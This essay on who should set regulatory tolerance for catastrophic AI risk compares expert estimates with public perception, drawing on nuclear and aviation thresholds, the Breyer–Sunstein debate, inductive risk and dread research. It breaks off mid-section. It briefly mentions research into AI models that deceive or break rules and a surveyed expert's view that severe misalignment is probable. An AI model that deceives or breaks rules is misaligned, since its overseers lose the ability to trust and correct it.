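# Whose Perceptions of AI Risk Should Set Regulatory Risk Tolerance

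## Risk estimates, risk tolerance and the question of who decides

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a decision-maker will permit, given the benefits. Regulators set this level, explicitly or implicitly, whenever they license a reactor or certify an aircraft, and experts and the public often disagree about what it should be. Many researchers worry about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A government that shares this worry must likewise decide how much of that risk to allow, and whose judgement should count.

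Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. The regulator's staff have an expert estimate that the release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading, within a year, to a disaster that kills a million people. They also have a poll in which 60 percent of adults oppose the release. (Both figures are hypothetical.) The regulator doesn't have to side with either the experts or the public, because the estimate and the poll don't answer the same question. The decision involves three questions: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of it is tolerable. The estimate covers only the first two, while a person's answer to the poll can reflect all three. Someone who opposes the release may think disaster is more likely than the experts do, may accept the estimate but think the benefits are too small, or may object to a company taking this risk on other people's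 behalf. The regulator can't tell from the poll result which of these reasons explain the opposition.

Real surveys present the same difficulty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard book talk, used a survey of AI researchers as its benchmark for the probability of catastrophe, and polls of students and the general public as its benchmarks for how high a priority the risk should be. Treating those two kinds of survey as "what experts think" and "what the public thinks" would mean comparing answers to different questions.

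Pollsters can ask people how large they think a risk is separately from whether they would accept it. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), members of the public read a scenario about generative AI in legal disputes and rated it on five-point scales. The average ratings were 3.02 for the severity of the risks, 3.62 for their magnitude (roughly, how many people they would affect) and 3.68 for the plausibility of the scenario. The researchers measured willingness to accept the risk separately, then analysed which factors predicted it. A poll designed this way would be much more useful to the regulator than a single question about release.

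### Why likelihood and severity do not settle tolerance

People may tolerate more of one risk than of another that is just as likely and just as severe. In 1992 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed Britain's nuclear plants, published a guide for the general public, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. In it, HSE observed that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning that childbirth carries a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000. Yet 1 in 10,000 a year is also the most that HSE would let any large industrial plant impose on a member of the public. Both are risks of death, with odds of the same order, but they differ in who benefits and who made the choice, and a risk estimate includes neither of these facts.

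*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists three judgements that a decision-maker has to add to a risk estimate: how to weigh the harms against the benefits, how much the cost of reducing the risk should count, and how cautious to be when all of these quantities are uncertain. Two regulators with the same estimate could differ on each judgement without either making a factual mistake.

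Koessler and colleagues cite a survey showing that official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people differ widely. Britain's limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Switzerland's limits for fixed installations and tunnels set the same two boundaries at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is stricter by a factor of 100,000. Some of the gap probably exists because a single installation is much smaller in scale than a country's traffic in chemicals, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

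Leaving risk estimates to experts and judgments of tolerability to everyone else does not fully separate the two, because estimators have to decide what to count. HSE noted that deaths from radiation-induced cancer mostly come late in life and shorten the victim's life by about 15 years, compared with about 35 for a fatal accident. An analyst may count a cancer death as a full death or as 15/35 of one (about 0.43), and the second choice cuts the estimate by more than half. For AI, Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month window would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes another choice that AI companies make in different ways. Many report only the risk that a model adds to a baseline, which may be the company's own previous model or a competitor's. If every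 company measures from the latest release, total risk can climb while each reported increment stays small.

Values affect risk estimates through the choice of what to measure. But once the analyst has specified the harm, the period and the baseline, there is a fact about how likely the harm is, so an estimate can be right or wrong and isn't merely an opinion.

### The terms

A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Evidence can count against it. If engineers estimate that a failure will happen once in a million flights and it happens twice in a year, their estimate is probably wrong. Risk tolerance is the level of risk people are willing to accept. An accident record can't show that level to be false, though it can still be reckless, unfair or inconsistent with levels set elsewhere.

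HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is, while people who tolerate one live with it for the sake of some benefit and expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

A risk threshold is a risk tolerance written down as a probability and severity of harm above which an activity may not go ahead, or not without further safeguards. Decision-makers can have a tolerance without a threshold. For example, any frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) accepts some level of risk when it releases a model, whether or not it has stated that level. These companies usually publish capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, that trigger extra safeguards. As Ziosi and colleagues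 explain, a capability threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out how likely it is, which also depends on factors such as how many people would attempt an attack. Every capability threshold reflects some risk tolerance, but outsiders may not be able to work out what it is.

Risk appetite is how much risk a person or firm is willing to take in pursuit of its own goals. Some management standards use the term to mean a company's risk thresholds, which does little harm when the company is risking its own money. With frontier AI, the potential victims are mostly outsiders, so a developer's appetite can differ from society's tolerance. At present, developers largely set the tolerated level themselves. For one of the developers it assessed, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports no evidence that the company had asked the public what level would be acceptable.

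Perceived risk is how risky people judge something to be, including qualities that a probability does not capture. One of these is dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal. HSE mentioned a suggestion that people are readier to tolerate sudden death by electricity at home, which then killed about 40 people a year in Britain, than a more insidious hazard such as poisoning. People could have this preference even if they knew the number of deaths. High perceived risk may reflect a mistaken estimate, a low tolerance for that kind of harm, or both, and much of the argument between experts and the lay public is about which it is. The lay public are people without specialist knowledge of a technology, though they may still know a good deal about its effects on them.

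### Thresholds in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known numerical risk limit comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls for any catastrophic failure condition to have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. "Catastrophic" means that the failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. This is a far lower threshold than the word implies in discussions of AI. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

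According to the FAA guidance, the figure dates from the 1960s, when the British authority that certified Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that around 10 percent of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That put the ceiling for all system faults combined at one in 10 million flight-hours. Checking every hazard against a shared ceiling was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of one in a billion. The threshold therefore began as the accident rate that passengers were already living with, reduced using two rough assumptions. The FAA has kept it because safety in service has proved acceptable, but it warns manufacturers that meeting the number is not enough on its own.

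Britain's nuclear levels concern one person's chance of dying in a year. HSE arrived at them through public inquiries and consultation, and its successor as nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), restates them in the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as is reasonably practicable. (Koessler and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues both give these levels "per plant-year", which makes them look like accident rates for a power station. They are risks to an individual.)

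If everyone in a town of 100,000 people faced exactly the 1 in 10,000 limit, about ten would die from that cause each year. At 1 in a million, about one would die each decade. A nuclear plant exposes only its neighbours to risks near these levels, whereas an AI catastrophe could reach everyone. Across a world population of about 8 billion, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year means 800,000 expected deaths annually, and a risk of 1 in a million means 8,000.

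Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people could die together. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of human extinction gives each person a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of dying, so it would be right at the British limit, just like a chemical works that exposed only its neighbours to the same individual risk. Regulators therefore add separate, stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For nuclear accidents causing 100 or more deaths, ONR uses 1 in 100,000 a year as the upper level and 1 in 10 million as the level below which inspectors look no further.

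Whether the hypothetical AI model's risk is acceptable depends on which kind of limit applies. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is 100 expected deaths. Spread over the world's population, that gives each person a risk of about 1 in 80 million for the year, far inside the "broadly acceptable" region. But the 1 in 10,000 chance is ten times ONR's limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths, even though that limit is no stricter for an accident that kills a million. The regulator could cite respectable precedent for allowing the release or for blocking it, and a better estimate would not help unless it changed the estimated risk greatly.

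### The technocratic view and the democratic view

According to the technocratic view, regulation should follow expert estimates even when public fears differ. Its defenders can grant that tolerance is a value judgement. They argue that society has already made this judgement through the risks people accept when they drive or take dangerous jobs, and that regulators ought to apply it evenly. Money and attention are limited, so a regulator that spends heavily on a small risk because people fear it has less left for a larger risk they do not fear, and more people die. Defenders therefore see deferring to experts as a way to treat every life as equally worth saving, including the lives of people whose deaths would not make the news. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* reflects this view when it calls for action that is proportionate, consistent and based on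 evidence of what is most cost-effective, though it also tells officials to involve the public. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) records a related complaint that rules guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of protection often rest in practice on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, which alarms people and achieves safety at disproportionate cost.

The democratic view holds that the people exposed to a risk are entitled to a say in how much of it is tolerated. Its best argument applies even if experts estimate the probability perfectly and the public estimates it badly. Someone must still decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and those benefits may go to different people from the ones who would be harmed. HSE reasoned in 1992 that once society regulates a risk, the judgement is no longer in the hands of the individuals who bear it, and that a decision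 which redistributes large benefits and costs should go through public discussion and representative institutions like any other such decision. It concluded that these final judgements are "not matters for experts alone". The risks people accept on the road don't show how much risk they would tolerate from others, because people can reasonably demand more protection from a danger imposed on them than from one they chose. The democratic view doesn't require regulators to obey polls. HSE thought the public was also entitled to the best possible technical advice, which respondents don't get in a snap poll.

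These positions overlap. A defender of the democratic view can want experts to estimate the risks, and a technocrat can want parliament to set the threshold. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when a properly informed public still refuses a risk that experts consider small relative to its benefit.

### Kinds of expert

Both views assume that someone can identify the experts. This is fairly easy for a reactor or an airliner, because the engineers who understand the machine also have decades of failure data and well-tested methods for turning it into probabilities. In AI, these kinds of knowledge mostly belong to different people.

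Machine-learning researchers know how developers train models and what current methods can and can't do, but may never have studied how accidents happen in large organisations. Safety researchers look for ways in which models deceive, break rules or assist attackers. They are likely to know the most about how things could go wrong, but that doesn't mean they know how often things will. Risk analysts from fields such as nuclear engineering and insurance can break a disaster down into steps and estimate the probability of each, but they depend on others to judge whether the steps are realistic. Forecasters practise putting probabilities on events and record how accurate they were. Their records are useful evidence, but they come mainly from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record on human extinction.

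A single expert panel can include all of these people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from around the world, and their comments differed widely. One doubted that AI tools able to create their own goals exist yet, except perhaps in private testing at large laboratories. Another thought severe misalignment between a system's values and human ones "remains probable" even after safeguards. Whoever picks the panel has considerable influence over its estimate.

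Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on the number and capabilities of malicious actors and on where society is vulnerable. Estimating the chance of an AI-assisted attack requires both kinds of information, and an independent academic may have neither.

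## The argument for deferring to expert estimates

Two American legal scholars developed the most influential version of the technocratic view. Stephen Breyer, in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), asked why the United States spent heavily on some tiny health risks while neglecting larger ones. Breyer was then a federal appeals judge and joined the Supreme Court a year later. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who went on to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, made a fuller case in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005). Their argument has four premises:

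- Experts estimate risks more accurately than the public does.
- Most of the gap between expert and public judgements comes from mistakes by the public.
- On reflection, citizens would want the policy that saves the most lives for the money.
- A body insulated from politics can deliver that policy.

If all four are true, a regulator who follows the experts gives citizens what they would ask for if they knew the facts, so deferring to experts isn't really undemocratic.

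One of Breyer's examples came from a case in his own court. A company fought an order to finish cleaning up a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. The remaining work would have cost about $9.3 million. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days, but no children played there because the site was a swamp.

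Breyer thought cases like this came from a cycle. Publicity about a hazard alarms people, Congress responds with strict and detailed laws, and agencies fill the gaps in the science with cautious assumptions. Those assumptions produce frightening numbers, which lead to more publicity. To break the cycle, he proposed a small, elite group of civil servants with experience in several agencies and in Congress. It would have enough independence, prestige and authority to compare risks across government programmes and shift effort where it would save more lives.

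Sunstein added the psychological explanation that people judge risks using mental shortcuts, which make them neglect probabilities and pick up fears from one another. He wanted agencies to check every safety rule with cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on the deaths a rule would prevent and compares it with the rule's cost.

### The evidence on misallocated spending

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked its experts to rank 31 environmental problems. Ann Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions* (1997) that they put indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground) and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. In Roper polls from about the same time, the public put chemical waste disposal and water pollution first and ranked indoor air pollution much lower. The EPA acknowledged that its priorities were closer to the public's ranking than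 to its experts'. If the experts were right, the agency was spending too much on waste dumps and too little on radon.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tammy Tengs and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injury and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. At these medians, $100 million would save about 5,300 years of life through medicine and about 36 through toxin control. In 1996, Tengs and John Graham estimated that moving money from the least to the most cost-effective measures in a smaller sample could save about 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost.

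Breyer relied on a similar table of federal rules, based on work by John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office. Morrall's 1986 version ranged from $100,000 per life saved for the cheapest rules to $72 billion for a limit on formaldehyde in workplaces. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling showed in 1998 that the most extreme figures depended heavily on Morrall's own adjustments. He had replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones and discounted future lives at 10 percent a year. At that rate, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as preventing about 0.06 of a death today, which makes a rule against a slow-acting carcinogen look 17 times as expensive per life saved. Several of the costliest rules in the table had never taken effect.

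Even with these corrections, the spread in cost-effectiveness is probably large, and some of the estimated deaths are real. But it's less clear that better regulation could prevent all of them. Companies pay most of the cost of controlling toxins, and a regulator who drops a rule can't send the savings to a hospital. The figures also don't show that public fear caused the misallocation, since lobbying, old statutes and court rulings affect spending too.

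### Whether experts estimate risks better

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviews the nine studies that had compared the two groups. It finds little support for the seemingly obvious claim that experts judge risk more accurately than other people.

Most of the nine studies had never measured accuracy. They showed that experts usually saw less risk than the public did, and readers assumed that the experts were right. The accepted view rested on one 1985 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues, in which 15 experts and three lay groups rated the riskiness of 30 hazards. The experts' ratings correlated with annual deaths at 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups' ratings.

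Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give two reasons to doubt that this result shows superior knowledge. The hazards included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans, and probably none of the 15 experts had real expertise in all of them. The instructions also asked for ratings of "risk" without making clear that accuracy would be judged against death tolls. The experts seem to have rated the hazards by deaths, while many of the lay participants may have interpreted "risk" more broadly.

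Wright, Bolger and Rowe also ran a better test. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (2002) compared life insurance underwriters, who assess the risk of death for a living, with university students. Both groups ranked causes of death fairly well but overestimated how likely those causes were. The students were no worse than the underwriters at estimating the chance of dying from something or the chance that it would be fatal if it happened. The underwriters were better at estimating how many times more deadly one event was than another, but both groups underestimated these ratios.

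Wright and colleagues think professionals do so little better than students because they lack feedback. Insurers judge trainee underwriters by how closely they agree with senior ones. If an underwriter wrongly accepts a customer, the insurer may not discover the mistake until the customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. Underwriters can therefore spend a whole career learning to agree with each other without finding out whether their judgments are right.

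Some experts estimate probabilities very well. Researchers test this by checking calibration. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events rated at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. American weather forecasters have excellent calibration, and studies have also found good results for expert bridge players and for forecasts of interest rates. Clinical psychologists and judges of maize did badly. In an earlier review, Bolger and Wright counted six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed poorly. They argued that experts can perform well only when the task matches their normal work and outcomes arrive often enough to learn from, conditions that weather forecasters meet.

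Where feedback is poor, experts tend to be overconfident. In 1976, Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven leading geotechnical engineers to predict how high builders could raise an embankment before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would happen once in 128 tries. Their errors probably weren't independent, since engineers learn similar methods, but that makes agreement among experts weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom cites work listing other common failings of expert analysis, such as leaving out human error and overlooking the possibility that one fault disables several safeguards at once, both of which make a system look safer than it is.

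Nine studies with weak methods can't establish that the public is generally as accurate as experts, and experts on a particular technology usually know about mechanisms and past failures that most people have never heard of. A fair reading is that expertise improves risk estimates where experts can find out when they were wrong, and that a job title is poor evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

### Whether public fears are mistakes

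Sunstein had good evidence that people make mistakes about probability. Bostrom reviews findings that people overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones, and overestimate the likelihood of events that appear often in the news. They also fail to see how quickly a small risk adds up over repeated exposures, and prefer eliminating a small risk entirely to making a bigger cut in a larger one.

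*Fear of Democracy* (2006), the best-known objection to Sunstein, concedes most of this. In this review of *Laws of Fear*, the law professor Dan Kahan, with Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil, argues that Sunstein overlooked cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce one's view of how society should be organised. In the gun control debate, for example, people who prize self-reliance tend to worry about being unarmed if attacked, while people who put more weight on collective security tend to worry about accidents and shootings. Each group's factual beliefs about which danger is greater fit its view of a good society.

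If mental shortcuts caused most disputes about risk, the typical dispute would set the public against the experts. But in the conflicts over guns, climate change and nuclear power, large parts of the public are on opposite sides, even though everyone has the same mental shortcuts. If fears instead express values, the cost-benefit analysis Sunstein favours not only corrects factual errors but also removes from the law a disagreement about what kind of society people want, on which experts have no special authority. Kahan and the other reviewers suggest that removing that disagreement may even be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, since open political fights over whose worldview the law endorses can be divisive and illiberal.

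In his reply, *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein accepted that culture shapes beliefs about risk but denied that this makes those beliefs more worthy of deference. He argued that cultural cognition is mostly another product of bounded rationality, the mind's limited capacity to process information, because people who don't have time to study a risk adopt the beliefs of those around them. Officials shouldn't ignore people's values, Sunstein wrote, but "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered that worldviews influence expert assessments as well as popular ones, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular assessments as products of bounded rationality.

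Kahan then spent a decade testing Sunstein's explanation. If cultural disputes about risk came from lazy thinking, the people most inclined to reason carefully should agree more with experts and with each other. Kahan reports in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) that several studies found the opposite. The people who scored highest on measures of careful reasoning were the most polarised about climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. Kahan's explanation is that people use their reasoning ability to defend their group's beliefs.

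These results count against Sunstein's diagnosis, but they are much weaker evidence that regulators should defer to the beliefs in question. Whether human activity is warming the climate is a question of fact, and a clever person who reasons their way to the wrong answer out of loyalty is still mistaken. Kahan's findings arguably make the problem worse for advocates of democratic control, because they suggest that teaching people to reason better won't make them agree on the facts. But the findings also weaken the case for trusting experts outside their own field, since experts usually reason well.

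A regulator could make some progress by asking whether people still object after their factual errors are corrected. Suppose two people oppose a nuclear plant. One thinks the reactor could explode like an atomic bomb, and drops the objection on learning that it can't. The other accepts the official accident estimates but doesn't want the region to depend on a technology that only a few specialists can control. Sunstein's reply applies only to the first person.

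### Whether citizens would choose the most lives saved

A strong argument supports the premise about what citizens want on reflection. Someone who didn't know which hazard would threaten them would want money to go wherever it prevented the most deaths, because that would give them the best chance of surviving. Anyone who favours a less efficient policy has to justify the additional deaths it would allow.

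The main difficulty with deferring to experts is that people know something about which risks they face. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter from a 1989 National Academies report on risk communication, gives the example of pesticides, which have made wholesome food more available and improved the diets of people on low incomes, but expose farm workers to dangerous chemicals. The total danger to society may have fallen a great deal, but a farm worker could understand this and still object. A policy of minimising total deaths would count the danger the worker objects to only as part of the total.

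The EPA's radon ranking raises a similar problem. Radon may well kill more people than waste dumps do, but it comes from the ground and a homeowner can test for it, whereas a dump exists because a company chose to put it there. Citizens could reasonably want the government to act against the company first. They could also decide, after thinking about it, that this preference leads to too many deaths. Sunstein and Breyer predict that they would, but neither the spending figures nor the psychology of error shows that this prediction is right. Kahan's work suggests that citizens with different worldviews would reach different answers after reflection.

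### Inductive risk

Even if citizens agreed on saving the most lives, a panel of experts would have to make value judgements to carry out their wishes. The reason is what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner set out the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people would rightly demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

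Suppose that wrongly calling a chemical safe does 99 times as much damage as wrongly restricting it, and that *p* is the probability that it is harmful. Calling it safe has an expected damage of 99*p*, and restricting it has an expected damage of 1 − *p*, so calling it safe is better only if *p* is below 1 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50 percent. Two toxicologists who both put the chance of harm at 10 percent could therefore disagree about whether to call the chemical safe, solely because they disagree about how bad each mistake is.

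The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the 10 percent and leave the cut-off to someone with political authority. This is good advice for regulators, and it fits the distinction between a risk estimate and a risk tolerance. But Rudner had anticipated the objection, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct.

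Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that scientists face the same kind of choice long before they have a number to report. Douglas's main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours, because some of the slides were ambiguous. Pathologists who count borderline cases as tumours will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers than those who call them harmless. The estimate that reaches a regulator already reflects these choices.

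Choosing which animals to test involves a similar trade-off. The National Academies describe a review of 38 compounds known or suspected to cause birth defects in humans. Of these, 85 percent caused birth defects in mice but only 30 percent did in primates. An agency that required a positive result in primates before acting would have missed most of them. Acting on any positive result in mice would catch more, but would probably also restrict some chemicals that are harmless to people.

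Some evidence suggests that scientists take the consequences of error into account. Bostrom reports that Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found women and younger scientists more likely than their colleagues to support cautious models of how harm rises with dose when the purpose was policy rather than science. They also found that university scientists saw greater risks from nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists who worked as business consultants did. Breyer's elite group would be free of pressure from Congress, but its members would still bring the habits of their professions and former employers. The influence of whoever appointed them would also be harder for the public to notice than a vote in Congress.

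Inductive risk doesn't make expert estimates arbitrary. With plenty of data, a cautious analyst and a bold one will reach similar estimates. Their starting assumptions matter most when data are scarce.

### Hazards with no record of accidents

Breyer and Sunstein mostly wrote about hazards such as carcinogens and pollution, for which researchers have at least some data on deaths or from animal tests. The premise that experts estimate risk better is much weaker for a hazard that has never caused an accident. Wright and colleagues conclude that when harmful events happen rarely or never, experts can't learn from outcomes and their estimates of the risk are suspect. Their example is mad cow disease. In the early 1990s, British politicians used expert predictions selectively to reassure people that beef was safe, and people later died from the human form of the disease. Experts then had trouble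 estimating how many more would die. In 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues modelled the epidemic and could not rule out 136,000 deaths in Britain, where fewer than 200 people have died from the disease so far.

The risk analysts' method of breaking a disaster into steps only partly makes up for a missing record. It works well if engineers have tested each component, as they have with many reactor parts. But if the probabilities of the steps are also guesses, multiplying them can compound the errors. Wright and colleagues report that probabilities calculated this way were no better calibrated than direct guesses about the same events.

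Experts would still know more than the public about how the hazard works, and a regulator should defer to them on any step that someone has tested. This evidence doesn't suggest that lay people would estimate the overall probability better. But the regulator would no longer have a standard for calling the public's estimate a mistake. When the public fears radon less than experts do, studies of lung cancer in miners can show who is closer to the truth. Without equivalent evidence for the new hazard, a regulator who attributes the gap to public error is mostly assuming that the experts are right. The regulator can still correct specific errors, such as a belief that contradicts known physics.

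The claim that citizens would want to save the most lives doesn't depend on an accident record, so it is as plausible for AI as for any other risk. But it gives less guidance for AI, because nobody can say with much confidence which policy would save the most lives. An insulated body could still usefully keep a sudden panic from determining policy. However, its estimates would depend heavily on how cautious its members chose to be, and if those estimates were 100 times too low, the body might not find out until the first disaster.

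## Dread, control and catastrophe: what lay judgements of risk contain

When people call a technology risky, they may mean more than that it kills many people. In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein set out to discover what else people mean. They used the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on the same set of scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. The method produced the main evidence that public fears include concerns missing from death statistics.

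### Rating 30 hazards

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups to judge 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Three of the groups were lay people from Eugene: 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 students and 25 members of the Active Club (a business and professional club). The fourth group was only 15 professional risk assessors from around the United States. Each person put the hazards in order of risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a hazard that seemed 20 times as risky got 200.

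The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, while no lay group put them higher than 17th. The experts' ratings correlated much more strongly with annual deaths than the lay groups' ratings did, and later writers took this as proof that experts judge risk more accurately.

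Mistaken beliefs about death tolls probably don't fully explain the lay groups' lower correlations. When the researchers asked for estimates of annual deaths, the League members and students guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, yet they had ranked it first for risk. Their estimates for a disastrous year help to explain why. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in such a year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000.

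The researchers also had all four groups rate each hazard on nine seven-point scales. These covered:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon death follows
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far personal skill can prevent harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
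- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Risks that people take voluntarily, for example, usually also seemed well understood and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical technique for summarising a large set of scores with a few underlying ones, and found that two were enough. One, dread, was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening. The other, unfamiliarity, was high for hazards that seemed new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Later studies placed lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits under dread as well.

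Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of almost every scale. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from these groups' ratings of dread and lethality and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts rated the hazards on the nine scales much as everyone else did, but their risk scores had no relationship to any of those ratings. They apparently agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but didn't count this as part of its "risk".

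Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated an early version of the study in 2013 with 83 people recruited online across the United States (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). The order of the perceived risks had barely changed since the 1970s, though nuclear power was now second to handguns. The same two factors appeared, and dread had become more influential.

### How much dread explains

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the psychometric results look stronger than they are because the researchers averaged each group's ratings before looking for patterns. Suppose two neighbours dread nuclear power equally, but one scores its risk at 300 and the other at 30. Their average may still be well above their average for X-rays, so dread will seem to explain the difference between the two technologies, but it doesn't explain why the neighbours disagree. In *Factors in Risk Perception*,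 Sjöberg (2000) wrote that the model explains only about 20 percent of the variance in the unaveraged data, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. The figure for risk tolerance may be lower, perhaps 15 percent, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, accepted that averaging inflates the results but pointed out that most studies using unaveraged data had also changed the question, from why some hazards seem riskier than others to why some people see more risk than others. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), found that the psychometric factors explained more about individuals than critics had thought.

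Dread predicts which technologies will alarm a population much better than it predicts which people will be alarmed. A regulator who sees a high average dread score for a technology shouldn't assume that most citizens share a settled view of it.

The statistics also can't show whether dread, or any other quality, is a good reason to regulate. One way to find out is to compare two hazards with the same number of expected deaths. If someone knows the numbers are equal and still wants stricter rules for one hazard, the preference can't come from a mistake about expected deaths. It may reflect a value or some other mistake.

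### Many deaths at once

Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people a year in separate accidents, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once. Both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. Over 50 years, the separate accidents would kill about 50,000 people, while the catastrophe would have a 95 percent chance of not happening at all. Someone who prefers the separate accidents is accepting almost certain deaths to avoid a small chance of far more.

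This can be sensible, partly because a million simultaneous deaths do damage that the death toll leaves out. A large country can lose 1,000 people a year to accidents without closing a hospital. Losing a million in a week could overwhelm its health service and perhaps its government, and more people would die as a result. An analyst who included those further deaths would not rate the two hazards as equal.

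Investigators can also learn from separate accidents, and everyone can see if the toll rises to 2,000. With the catastrophic hazard, the regulator would learn very little from 50 years without a disaster. The chance of going that long without one is 95 percent if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, and still 61 percent if it is 1 in 100. The estimate could therefore be ten times too low without anyone having reason to suspect it.

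The view that deaths matter more simply because they happen together is harder to defend. Someone who held it might accept 2,000 separate deaths a year to avoid the catastrophic hazard, which has an expected toll of 1,000 a year. The additional victims could ask why their lives count for less because they would die apart. Much of the case for regulators' stricter limits on large accidents can rest instead on wider damage and poor feedback.

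People can also be wrong about how bad a catastrophe would be. The US government's Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated that the worst credible nuclear accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, far fewer than many respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected. It put the odds against such an accident in a given year at about 2 million to one. But the 3,300 figure left out later cancer deaths, and a committee that reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was certain that it had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The respondents may well have overestimated the toll, but the official figure wasn't a reliable guide to how far off they were.

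### Control and unfamiliarity

On the psychometric scale for control, people rate how far a person can avoid death through skill or care. If driving and bridge collapses each killed 1,000 people a year, drivers could reduce their own risk by being careful, but people on a collapsing bridge could not. That would be a good reason for stricter rules on bridges.

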